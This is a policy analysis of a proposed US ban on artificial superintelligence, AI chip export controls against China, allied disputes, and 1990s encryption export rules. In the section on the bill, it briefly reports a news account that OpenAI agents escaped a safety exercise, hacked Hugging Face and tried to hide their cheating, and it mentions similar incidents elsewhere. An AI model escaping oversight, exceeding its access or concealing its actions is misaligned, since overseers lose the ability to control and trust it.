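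That argument works better for deployment than for development. A company can test a model before selling it, but cannot be sure when it starts training what the model will be able to do. The test of danger is worse, because no developer can safely find out whether a model could overthrow the government. The word "undermining" in the first summary might also cover a model that writes effective propaganda.

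The department could fix much of this by naming the tests and scores that count. Congress could also require proof that the developer knew the model would qualify. A third option is a presumption based on compute, as in MIRI's draft. The pause already uses a compute threshold, so it is much less open to a vagueness challenge than the permanent ban. Both could still be challenged under the First Amendment, because courts have not settled whether building a model is protected speech.

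The earlier *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines ASI more narrowly. A system would have to show all of several listed characteristics to count as ASI, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies. This makes the bill less likely to cover an ordinary product by accident, but it would also exclude a dangerous system that lacked just one characteristic.

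According to Roll Call, the Sanders–Casar bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as only a warning sign to watch for. If the bill bans every system that can deceive people, it would ban existing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating.

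### What the bill says about the rest of the world

The international part of the bill is mainly a statement of policy, although its sponsors say they want to prevent ASI "anywhere in the world". It would commit the United States to pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls". Roll Call reports that the new department would also have to work with the State Department towards agreements that ban ASI. These duties would fall on American officials and would not bind foreign developers.

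A president who opposed the policy could do very little and still claim to comply. The president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the senators voting must approve them. Congress can tell the executive branch to seek an agreement, but it cannot make China sign one or make American negotiators try hard. The president already has wide powers over exports, so the Act's reference to export controls would mostly encourage him to use them.

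Without an explicit clause, the ban itself would probably not bind anyone working abroad, whether foreign or American. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The sponsors say that "no person or entity" may develop ASI, but in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), the Supreme Court said that general words such as "any" do not overcome this presumption. Neither of the sponsors' summaries mentions work done abroad. Congress could extend the ban to American citizens and companies abroad, because it has the power to regulate them wherever they are.

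The law could still affect foreign developers. If Mistral or Moonshot sold an advanced model to American customers, the company would probably need a charter because the sale would take place partly in the United States. But the company could refuse to apply, lose the American market and keep building models.

### Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China

Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, had already introduced an AI bill that would apply to Americans abroad: S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would try to separate the American and Chinese AI industries in three ways, without limiting how powerful an AI anyone could build.

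- **Trade.** From 180 days after enactment, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property from China or export it there. The export ban includes re-exports from third countries and transfers within China. Deliberate violations would carry the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act, which are up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.
- **Research.** US persons could not do AI research or development in China, or work on it with Chinese universities, companies or government bodies. They also could not send research information to China or receive it from there. An organisation could be fined up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million, and violators would lose federal contracts, licences and grants. The government could also sue for three times its losses. A non-citizen convicted of this offence could face deportation.
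- **Investment.** After a year, US persons could not knowingly invest in or lend to Chinese AI companies that help the military, develop surveillance capabilities or are implicated in human rights abuses.

The scope of the research and investment bans depends on the definition of a US person, which includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and universities, and any person or company they control. An American firm therefore could not avoid the research ban by doing the work through a subsidiary in Singapore. Hawley's definition builds on the one in the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992, which caused disputes with allies by restricting trade with Cuba by American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

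S. 321 would leave most foreigners free to work with China. Mistral could run a joint laboratory with Alibaba as long as no US person controlled Mistral and the laboratory did not use American technology covered by the export ban. Chinese developers could also continue without American partners. The bill might slow them by cutting off chips, money and expertise, but it would not forbid them to build ASI.

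Its definitions are even looser than those in the Sanders–Casar bill. "Artificial intelligence" includes any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which could describe a spreadsheet. The trade ban extends to memory chips and hard drives made to run AI. Read literally, the import ban could prohibit Americans from buying a phone assembled in China if it has AI features. It could also prohibit them from downloading Kimi's weights, though customs officers cannot inspect a download, and the file would be available from servers in other countries.

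A ban on ASI could borrow Hawley's definition of a US person. Congress could then forbid OpenAI from training ASI through a company it controls in Dubai, and forbid American engineers from helping a foreign developer train it. The ban would still not cover developers with no American owners or staff.

### The case for acting first

The sponsors argue that companies have already lost control of weaker systems. Sanders's office cites the Hugging Face attack, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and the use of AI to create new viruses. It also points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if a model outran their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, endorsed the bill, according to the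 Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

These incidents are good evidence for stricter rules on testing and security, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban on ASI, because the models involved were well short of ASI and a company might learn from the failures. To justify a permanent ban, supporters also need MIRI's argument that a failure with ASI might be impossible to correct.

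The main objection is that development would move abroad, either because American companies left or because Chinese ones overtook them. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on ASI, take both possibilities seriously. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which they wrote before this bill appeared, argues against the ban on new American data centres that Sanders proposed in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) and warns that companies could build in the United Arab Emirates or China instead. Leahy and Alfour support banning ASI even if one country acts alone, but they would limit the computing power and models that lead to it only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined. By that reasoning, the Sanders–Casar ban is sound, but the pause should wait until enough countries have agreed to it.

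American companies would struggle to move abroad quickly. They would need a foreign site with enough electricity, permission to export tens of thousands of chips, and staff willing to move. They would still need a charter to sell the resulting models in the United States. But if the ban does not apply to them abroad, a company with enough money and a friendly host government could relocate within a few years. Hawley's control clause, backed by export controls, would largely close that loophole.

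China is the harder problem, because Chinese developers are three to six months behind American ones. A pause that lasted until a whole new department was set up would probably be longer than that, so Chinese developers might reach today's American frontier before the Americans could resume. It is uncertain how much further they could get with the chips they have and no newer American models to distil.

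Sanders replies that the United States and China must cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. The comparison supports him less than he suggests, because Reagan deployed medium-range missiles in Europe while asking the Soviets to give up theirs, rather than scrapping his own before negotiating. The 1987 treaty then removed both sides' missiles under inspection. Casar answers companies that object to a pause without a treaty by saying that no other industry is allowed to set its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address what China would do during the pause.

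Some people who share the sponsors' fears want something less drastic than the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

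### The Trump administration, China and the bill's prospects

President Trump opposes a pause. On 22 September, he told the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was referring to "super intelligence", the term he has ordered federal documents to use in place of "artificial intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general. Roll Call reports that he also described AI as a race in which the United States is far ahead of China and must stay ahead.

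His administration's oversight has been voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June he set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, and that he later announced an AI Force and an AI czar. Some members of Congress want more oversight. According to the same article, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills, though this request falls far short of supporting a ban.

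The United States and China have at least started to talk. On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name reflects Trump's change of vocabulary and does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about ASI. China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). An incident channel could help prevent an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds. The day after the announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety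 channel* (2026).

The Sanders–Casar bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and the Los Angeles Times described it as unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control. On 2 December, Sanders was still asking the Senate to act. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. That includes S. 321, which went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2025. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill want it to be a top Democratic priority in the next Congress. They would have to reintroduce it, and overriding a Trump veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

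## US and allied controls on AI chips since 2022

The Sanders–Casar bill would rely on diplomacy and export controls to restrain most foreign developers, and the United States has used export controls against China's AI industry since October 2022. These controls are the closest test so far of whether the United States and its allies can deny outsiders the means to build frontier AI. But the United States has tried only to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, and a ban would have to keep them below a fixed limit, which is harder.

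### The 2022 rules and the chips Nvidia designed around them

The US Commerce Department announced the first rules on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cites China's weapons programmes and surveillance as the reasons. Companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, which were then Nvidia's A100 and H100. They also needed one to equip a Chinese factory that could make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or comparably advanced memory. The department would normally refuse if a Chinese company owned the factory. US persons needed a licence to help any Chinese factory this advanced make chips, even if no American product was involved.

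Nvidia quickly designed a legal substitute. The first rules covered chips that both ran fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so the company cut the connection speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained on H800s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

In late 2023, the department closed that gap with a measure called total processing performance:

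total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number

An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives it a score of roughly 15,800. A data-centre chip needs an export licence if it scores 4,800 or more. It can also need one from 2,400, or even 1,600, if it has high performance for its area. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores 2,368.

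| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | No licence needed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed until spring 2025; licences granted that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Licences considered case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | Not allowed |

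The H20 does about a seventh as many operations per second as the H100. Reaching MIRI's proposed training limit in 90 days would take 320 H100s or about 2,100 H20s. Using H20s would cost more, but a large Chinese company could easily afford it. The H20 also has fast memory, so it runs finished models much better than its processing speed suggests.

### One chip, four countries

The foreign direct product rule applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, so the controls can cover a chip that no American company makes or sells. For example, they could cover a chip as fast as the H100 that a Singaporean company designs, has made in Taiwan with US equipment, and wants to sell to a data centre in Malaysia.

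1. The engineers in Singapore lay out the circuits with software from Cadence or Synopsys, which are American. That can make the chip a "direct product" of US software.
2. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan. It prints the circuits with a Dutch machine from ASML, but its factory also contains American machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. The rule covers the output of a plant if any "major component" of the plant is itself a product of US technology, so the American machines are enough even if the designers avoided American software.
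3. The chip scores about 15,800, well above the threshold.
4. The last test is the buyer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export control rules on foreign made goods to be amended*, a law firm's summary, stresses that a product can fall under the rule without needing a licence. Malaysia is not on the list of restricted destinations, so a Malaysian-owned data centre would probably not need one. Since October 2023, a buyer whose ultimate parent company is in China has needed one wherever the data centre is.

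If the Malaysian data centre belongs to a Chinese company, the seller in Singapore needs the US government's permission. If TSMC broke the rule, the Commerce Department could cut it off from American machines, spare parts and software, and TSMC could not make advanced chips for long without them.

The controls depend on a factory knowing who its customer is. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei, which had been subject to a version of the rule since 2020, used other design firms to order its Ascend chips from TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of the main Ascend dies this way. Each of Huawei's 910C chips uses two dies, so that was enough for about a million chips. The United States ordered TSMC to stop such shipments in November 2024, after Huawei had already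 obtained most of the dies.

In December 2024, the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, 2024). A machine could be covered just because it contained a chip made with US technology, as practically every modern machine does. But the department exempted countries with similar controls of their own, including the Netherlands and Japan.

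### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, under American pressure. In 2022, it still allowed ASML to sell China the older deep-ultraviolet machines. Factories can use these for advanced chips by printing one layer in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips.

The United States imposed its controls first and then negotiated with its allies, reaching an unpublished understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines in September. Neither country's rules named China or matched the American restrictions on servicing machines that Chinese factories already owned. Chinese companies used the delay to stock up, and in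 early 2024 they accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales.

The allies were reluctant partly because the United States was asking them to give up sales for a policy it had designed, while American companies competed for some of the same customers. Some governments also lacked the legal power to copy the American rules. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) examines this problem. South Korea had a separate complaint because, in September 2025, the Commerce Department withdrew the general permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix send American equipment to their own factories in China.

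The MATCH Act, a bill from senators of both parties, would give the US government 150 days to persuade allies to adopt comparable controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign equipment, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had already recommended using the foreign direct product rule in this way in *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The bill would also cover more deep-ultraviolet machines, along with repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories.

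The Netherlands is openly trying to stop the MATCH Act. Its government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that he aimed to stop it from passing. In early December, the Dutch parliament sent Congress a letter of protest while Prime Minister Rob Jetten looked for European support, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives sovereignty and the cost to ASML as the government's reasons. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1% in 2025. Its finance chief argues that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines.

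The protests have achieved little so far. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, though it had not yet voted on this one. The negotiators softened one clause so that ASML could still service restricted machines with American permission.

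The chip controls restrict sales to a rival, and the allies would lose only part of their revenue. A ban on AI would also require France to shut down Mistral's frontier work, so it would probably meet more resistance than the Dutch response suggests.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control AI chips worldwide with its AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three tiers.

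The United States and 18 partners were in the top tier and could buy chips without individual licences. China, Russia and North Korea were in the bottom tier, whose licence applications the Commerce Department would normally refuse. Most countries were in the middle tier and could import chips up to a national cap, which for most of them was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Approved data-centre companies could import more.

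The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models were exempt.

The tiers offended countries that considered themselves allies. Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. The other 17, including Poland, which hosts American troops, were in the middle tier with Switzerland and Israel. The European Commission objected that selling chips to Europeans was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Nvidia also attacked the rule, because it would have restricted sales to most of the company's potential foreign customers.

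The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so the system was never tested. Two months later, the administration published a plan to promote exports of American chips and models to allies. Even as written, the rule would have allowed a great deal of training. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine and a half months. They would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours.

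On the day it dropped the rule, the Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. The department believed that Huawei had probably developed them with American software or equipment and without the required licences, so anyone who used them without permission could be violating US law. It first announced that this applied "anywhere in the world". It soon removed those words but kept the legal theory, under which a Chinese company that trains a model in Shanghai on Ascend chips without permission is breaking US law. Chinese companies have ignored the guidance. It is more likely to deter companies elsewhere that need American suppliers, such as a bank in Malaysia or a telephone company in the Gulf.

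### How many chips Chinese developers still have

Chinese developers can get computing power by buying permitted chips, smuggling forbidden ones, renting chips in other countries, or using Chinese ones.

In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so they had to infer the total from reported cases and other indirect evidence. The central estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

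Until November 2026, Chinese companies could mostly rent AI chips abroad legally. A Chinese developer could use H100s in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without any chip crossing a border. The Diffusion Rule would have limited this, but it was rescinded, and the gap stayed open for another 18 months. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for certain chip shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, operators may also need a licence to use chips they already have for this purpose. On 23 November, the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that had long faced allegations of helping Chinese buyers get restricted chips.

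China's own production is growing from a low base. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and output may have grown considerably since. The shortage of fast memory, known as high-bandwidth memory, probably limits production more than the shortage of processors does. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Beijing has pressed for the restrictions to be eased.

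In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 to Tencent. None had shipped by then, partly because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them. Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

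To relate these numbers to a ban, the table assumes that one developer has all the chips from one of these sources in one place and runs them at 40% utilisation. It treats the smuggled and licensed chips as H100s and Huawei's chips as about 78% as fast as an H100, which is roughly right for the 910C.

| Source of chips | Number | Time to repeat Grok 4's run | Time to reach MIRI's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
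| Smuggled in 2024, central estimate | 140,000 | 103 days | 5 hours |
| Made by Huawei in 2025, US upper estimate | 200,000 | 93 days | 4½ hours |
| Licensed for Tencent, not shipped by May 2026 | 150,000 | 96 days | 4½ hours |
| All licensed by May 2026, not shipped by then | 880,000 | 16 days | 47 minutes |

No developer has all of these chips, and most of them are used to answer users' questions or run experiments. Huawei's chips are also harder to use for very large training runs, so the times to repeat Grok 4's run are underestimates. But even with only 1% of Huawei's 2025 output, Chinese developers could reach MIRI's limit (last column) within three weeks. Export controls might keep China from training the world's largest models, but they cannot realistically keep its training runs below a limit that low.

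### The lag of Chinese models

Since 2023, leading Chinese models have reached a given score on Epoch AI's index of overall capability an average of seven months after an American model first did. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months. That is a slightly different comparison, but most of the best open models are Chinese. Both figures roughly agree with the estimate of three to six months for September 2026.

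It is hard to say how much of this lag the controls caused. Chinese companies were behind before 2022, and nobody knows how far they would have got with unlimited H100s. Distillation may also explain some of their progress.

Critics think the controls failed. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that three years of tightening did not open a lasting gap between the US and China, and pushed China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient industry. They point out that on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They also argue that China would not have turned down Nvidia's H200 chips if it were desperate to win an AI race.

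The OpenRouter figure is weak evidence about who could build ASI first, because customers often pick a cheap model that is good enough. The point about H200s is stronger, but it supports more than one conclusion. China may be in no hurry, or it may be accepting a delay now so that the United States can never cut it off again. If the second is true, China is preparing for the kind of embargo that a ban would need.

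Defenders say the controls have worked where governments applied them. McGuire (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are among the most powerful tools the United States has for keeping its AI lead. The best evidence for this view comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Defenders can also attribute the controls' shortcomings to loopholes. Nvidia legally sold H800 chips to China for about a year. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a state-backed group in 2020, and the United States never blacklisted the new owner. Changxin, which leads China's efforts to make high-bandwidth memory, could still buy American equipment in September 2025.

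I think the defenders are probably right that the controls slowed China down, since companies do not smuggle chips they could do without.

 

But a ban would require the controls to stop rivals, not just slow them. Developers who are seven months behind the frontier reach each level of capability seven months after the leaders do. If American developers stopped, the same controls would have to hold rivals back for many years, and nothing since 2022 suggests that they could.

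The loopholes also share a cause: the US government has often put other goals ahead of restricting chip sales. It allowed H20 sales in 2025 in return for 15% of the proceeds, and then H200 sales for 25%. Congress is now trying to make such reversals harder. As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would cancel existing licences for Chinese buyers and require 30 days' notice to Congress before any new one. The version now attached to the defence bill would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months, according to Eastland. The third of the attached bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have location tracking or a similar safeguard, which is much the same technology that MIRI's inspectors would need.

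### Rare earths

China complained to the World Trade Organization about the controls in December 2022, but it has gained more by retaliating. In December 2024, the day after a new round of American chip controls, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors, to the United States. In April 2025, during the dispute over Trump's tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, some of which are essential for the strong magnets in cars and missiles.

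That second measure led the United States to loosen one of its own controls within months. The United States had just told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in July 2025, after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

In October 2025, China went further and copied the US foreign direct product rule. A manufacturer outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, or if it had used Chinese rare-earth technology to make them. China would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for making chips at 14 nanometres or finer. A Dutch company could therefore have needed Chinese permission to sell a machine to Taiwan, as well as US permission to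 sell one to China.

The rule has never taken full effect. China suspended it for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The ban on gallium and germanium is suspended until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licensing rules of April 2025 remain in force and that China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths. Other countries can build refineries, but that takes years, and until then China could make an AI ban very expensive for every country that enforced it.

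### Nexperia

An ally can be drawn into the conflict, as the Netherlands was over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, and the United States blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024. In September 2025, the United States extended such restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies, which would have included Nexperia.

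The next day, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, saying it wanted to stop the company from moving operations to China. According to Dutch court papers, American officials had warned in June that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. The warning shows how a US blacklist can put pressure on an ally's government, though it does not prove that the Dutch acted on American orders.

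China responded by banning exports of Nexperia chips packaged at its factory in Dongguan, and carmakers soon ran short. The two governments have since reversed their measures, but a Dutch court has stripped Wingtech of control of Nexperia, and the company's Dutch and Chinese sides remain divided, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. Nexperia's Dutch side is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others, while Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in China. Wingtech has also rejected a plan to split Nexperia that would leave it with only the Chinese business, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026).

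Chinese and Dutch courts are now issuing conflicting orders in the dispute over Nexperia. On 2 November 2026, a court in Dongguan barred several Nexperia managers and entities from transferring shares, assets or intellectual property. On 11 November, an Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. According to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the Dutch ruling has no force in China. It also warns that anyone who helps violate the Chinese orders may be liable under Chinese law.

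## US export controls on encryption software in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States used export controls to try to keep strong encryption software from foreigners, although customs officers cannot stop a file sent over the internet as they can a crate of chips at a border. The attempt shows how a government might try to contain AI models. It also led three Americans to sue over whether publishing code is speech.

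### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption were governments, and the State Department put it on its Munitions List alongside tanks and radar. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the department on what to control and worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use encryption to hide their messages.

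Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that anyone exporting a munition needed a licence that named the product and the final customer. Approval could take months, and companies that sold through shops often did not know who the final customer was. The Commerce Department had easier rules for civilian goods with military uses, under which officials considered foreign availability, or whether buyers could get the same product elsewhere. The munitions law had no such test, so the State Department could refuse a licence even for a product that foreign buyers could already get from other sources.

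The government made its first large concession in 1992, when it agreed to approve products quickly if they used either of two algorithms with keys of at most 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month. The table extends that estimate to longer keys.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time for a 1992 computer to try them all | US export policy |
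|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1×10¹² | 1 month | Quick approval for two algorithms from 1992 |
| 56 bits | 7.2×10¹⁶ | 5,500 years | Easier from 1997 for companies that promised to build in access for the authorities; easier for others from September 1998 |
| 64 bits | 1.8×10¹⁹ | 1.4 million years | No review of mass-market products from January 2000 |
| 128 bits | 3.4×10³⁸ | 2.6×10²⁵ years | Most sales permitted after a technical review from January 2000 |

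Intelligence agencies have equipment far more powerful than a personal computer. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit encryption key in 56 hours. Two months later the government relaxed its export rules for 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product, so Americans often got the weaker encryption allowed for export. Diffie and Landau believe this domestic effect became at least as important to the government as the effect on foreigners.

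### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

During the Cold War, the United States coordinated export controls with its allies through CoCom, a committee that included most of western Europe and Japan. CoCom existed mainly to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It closed in 1994, and two years later the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it, with 33 members that included Russia and other former enemies. Wassenaar members agree on a list of goods to control, but each government makes its own licensing decisions.

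The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement disagreed about encryption. Denmark had no controls, while France restricted its use even at home. The arrangement's rules also let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998, American negotiators persuaded the others to limit this exemption to 64-bit keys. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that ran the US controls, calls the change essential to close loopholes.

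American success in getting allies to restrict encryption exports was brief. A 1999 report for the European Parliament drew attention to Echelon, a network that the United States and Britain used to intercept commercial satellite traffic. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were spying on their companies, and a former CIA director, James Woolsey, acknowledged that this was at least partly true. European governments now wanted strong encryption as protection against the United States. In June 2000, the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports between its members and to close partners. The allies had cooperated while they saw the Soviet Union as the main threat, but they had less reason to do so once American eavesdropping also seemed to be a threat.

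### Karn and the difference between a book and a disk

In February 1994, Phil Karn, an American network engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part of the book was source code, which is program text that programmers can read. The department told Karn that the book needed no licence. He then asked about a disk containing the same source code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

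Karn sued and lost in March 1996. Richey (1996), the judge in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, assumed that the code was speech and applied the *O'Brien* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny from a Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. Under this test, a restriction must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, without restricting much more speech than necessary. Richey found that the government objected to what foreigners could do with the software, not to any idea in it. Karn pointed out that foreigners could already get the code online, but Richey refused to second-guess the president on foreign policy.

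Richey also accepted the distinction between the book and the disk. Someone abroad could type in or scan the printed code, but Karn conceded that this took more time and effort than using the disk. The government also had a legal reason to exempt books, because a licence requirement for them would have been very hard to defend under the First Amendment. The Commerce Department later kept the exemption for print but reserved the right to restrict pages that were easy to scan.

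No higher court decided whether Richey was right, and his opinion, as a trial court ruling, binds no other court. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back without reaching the constitutional question because the government had changed the rules. In February 1999, a new judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered a hearing in *Karn v. United States Department of State* on whether the book and the disk differed for someone who wanted a working program. The rules changed again before the case was decided. Karn (2000) says in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that he let the court dismiss his suit because he could now export the code.

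### Bernstein and the licence to publish

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it, less than four printed pages of source code, and instructions in English. The State Department said he needed a licence for all three, though it dropped the claim about the paper after he sued. Snuffle could not encrypt anything until a user added a hash function, a common type of program that Americans could export freely. One of Bernstein's aims was to show that controlling encryption but not hash functions was absurd.

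A trial judge in California ruled for Bernstein, and the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. On 6 May 1999, Fletcher, Bright and Nelson (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, split two to one in his favour. Judge Fletcher, writing for the majority, held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication. She applied a test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship:

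1. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time.
2. The applicant must be able to get a prompt court ruling.
3. The censor must go to court to stop publication, and must prove its case there.

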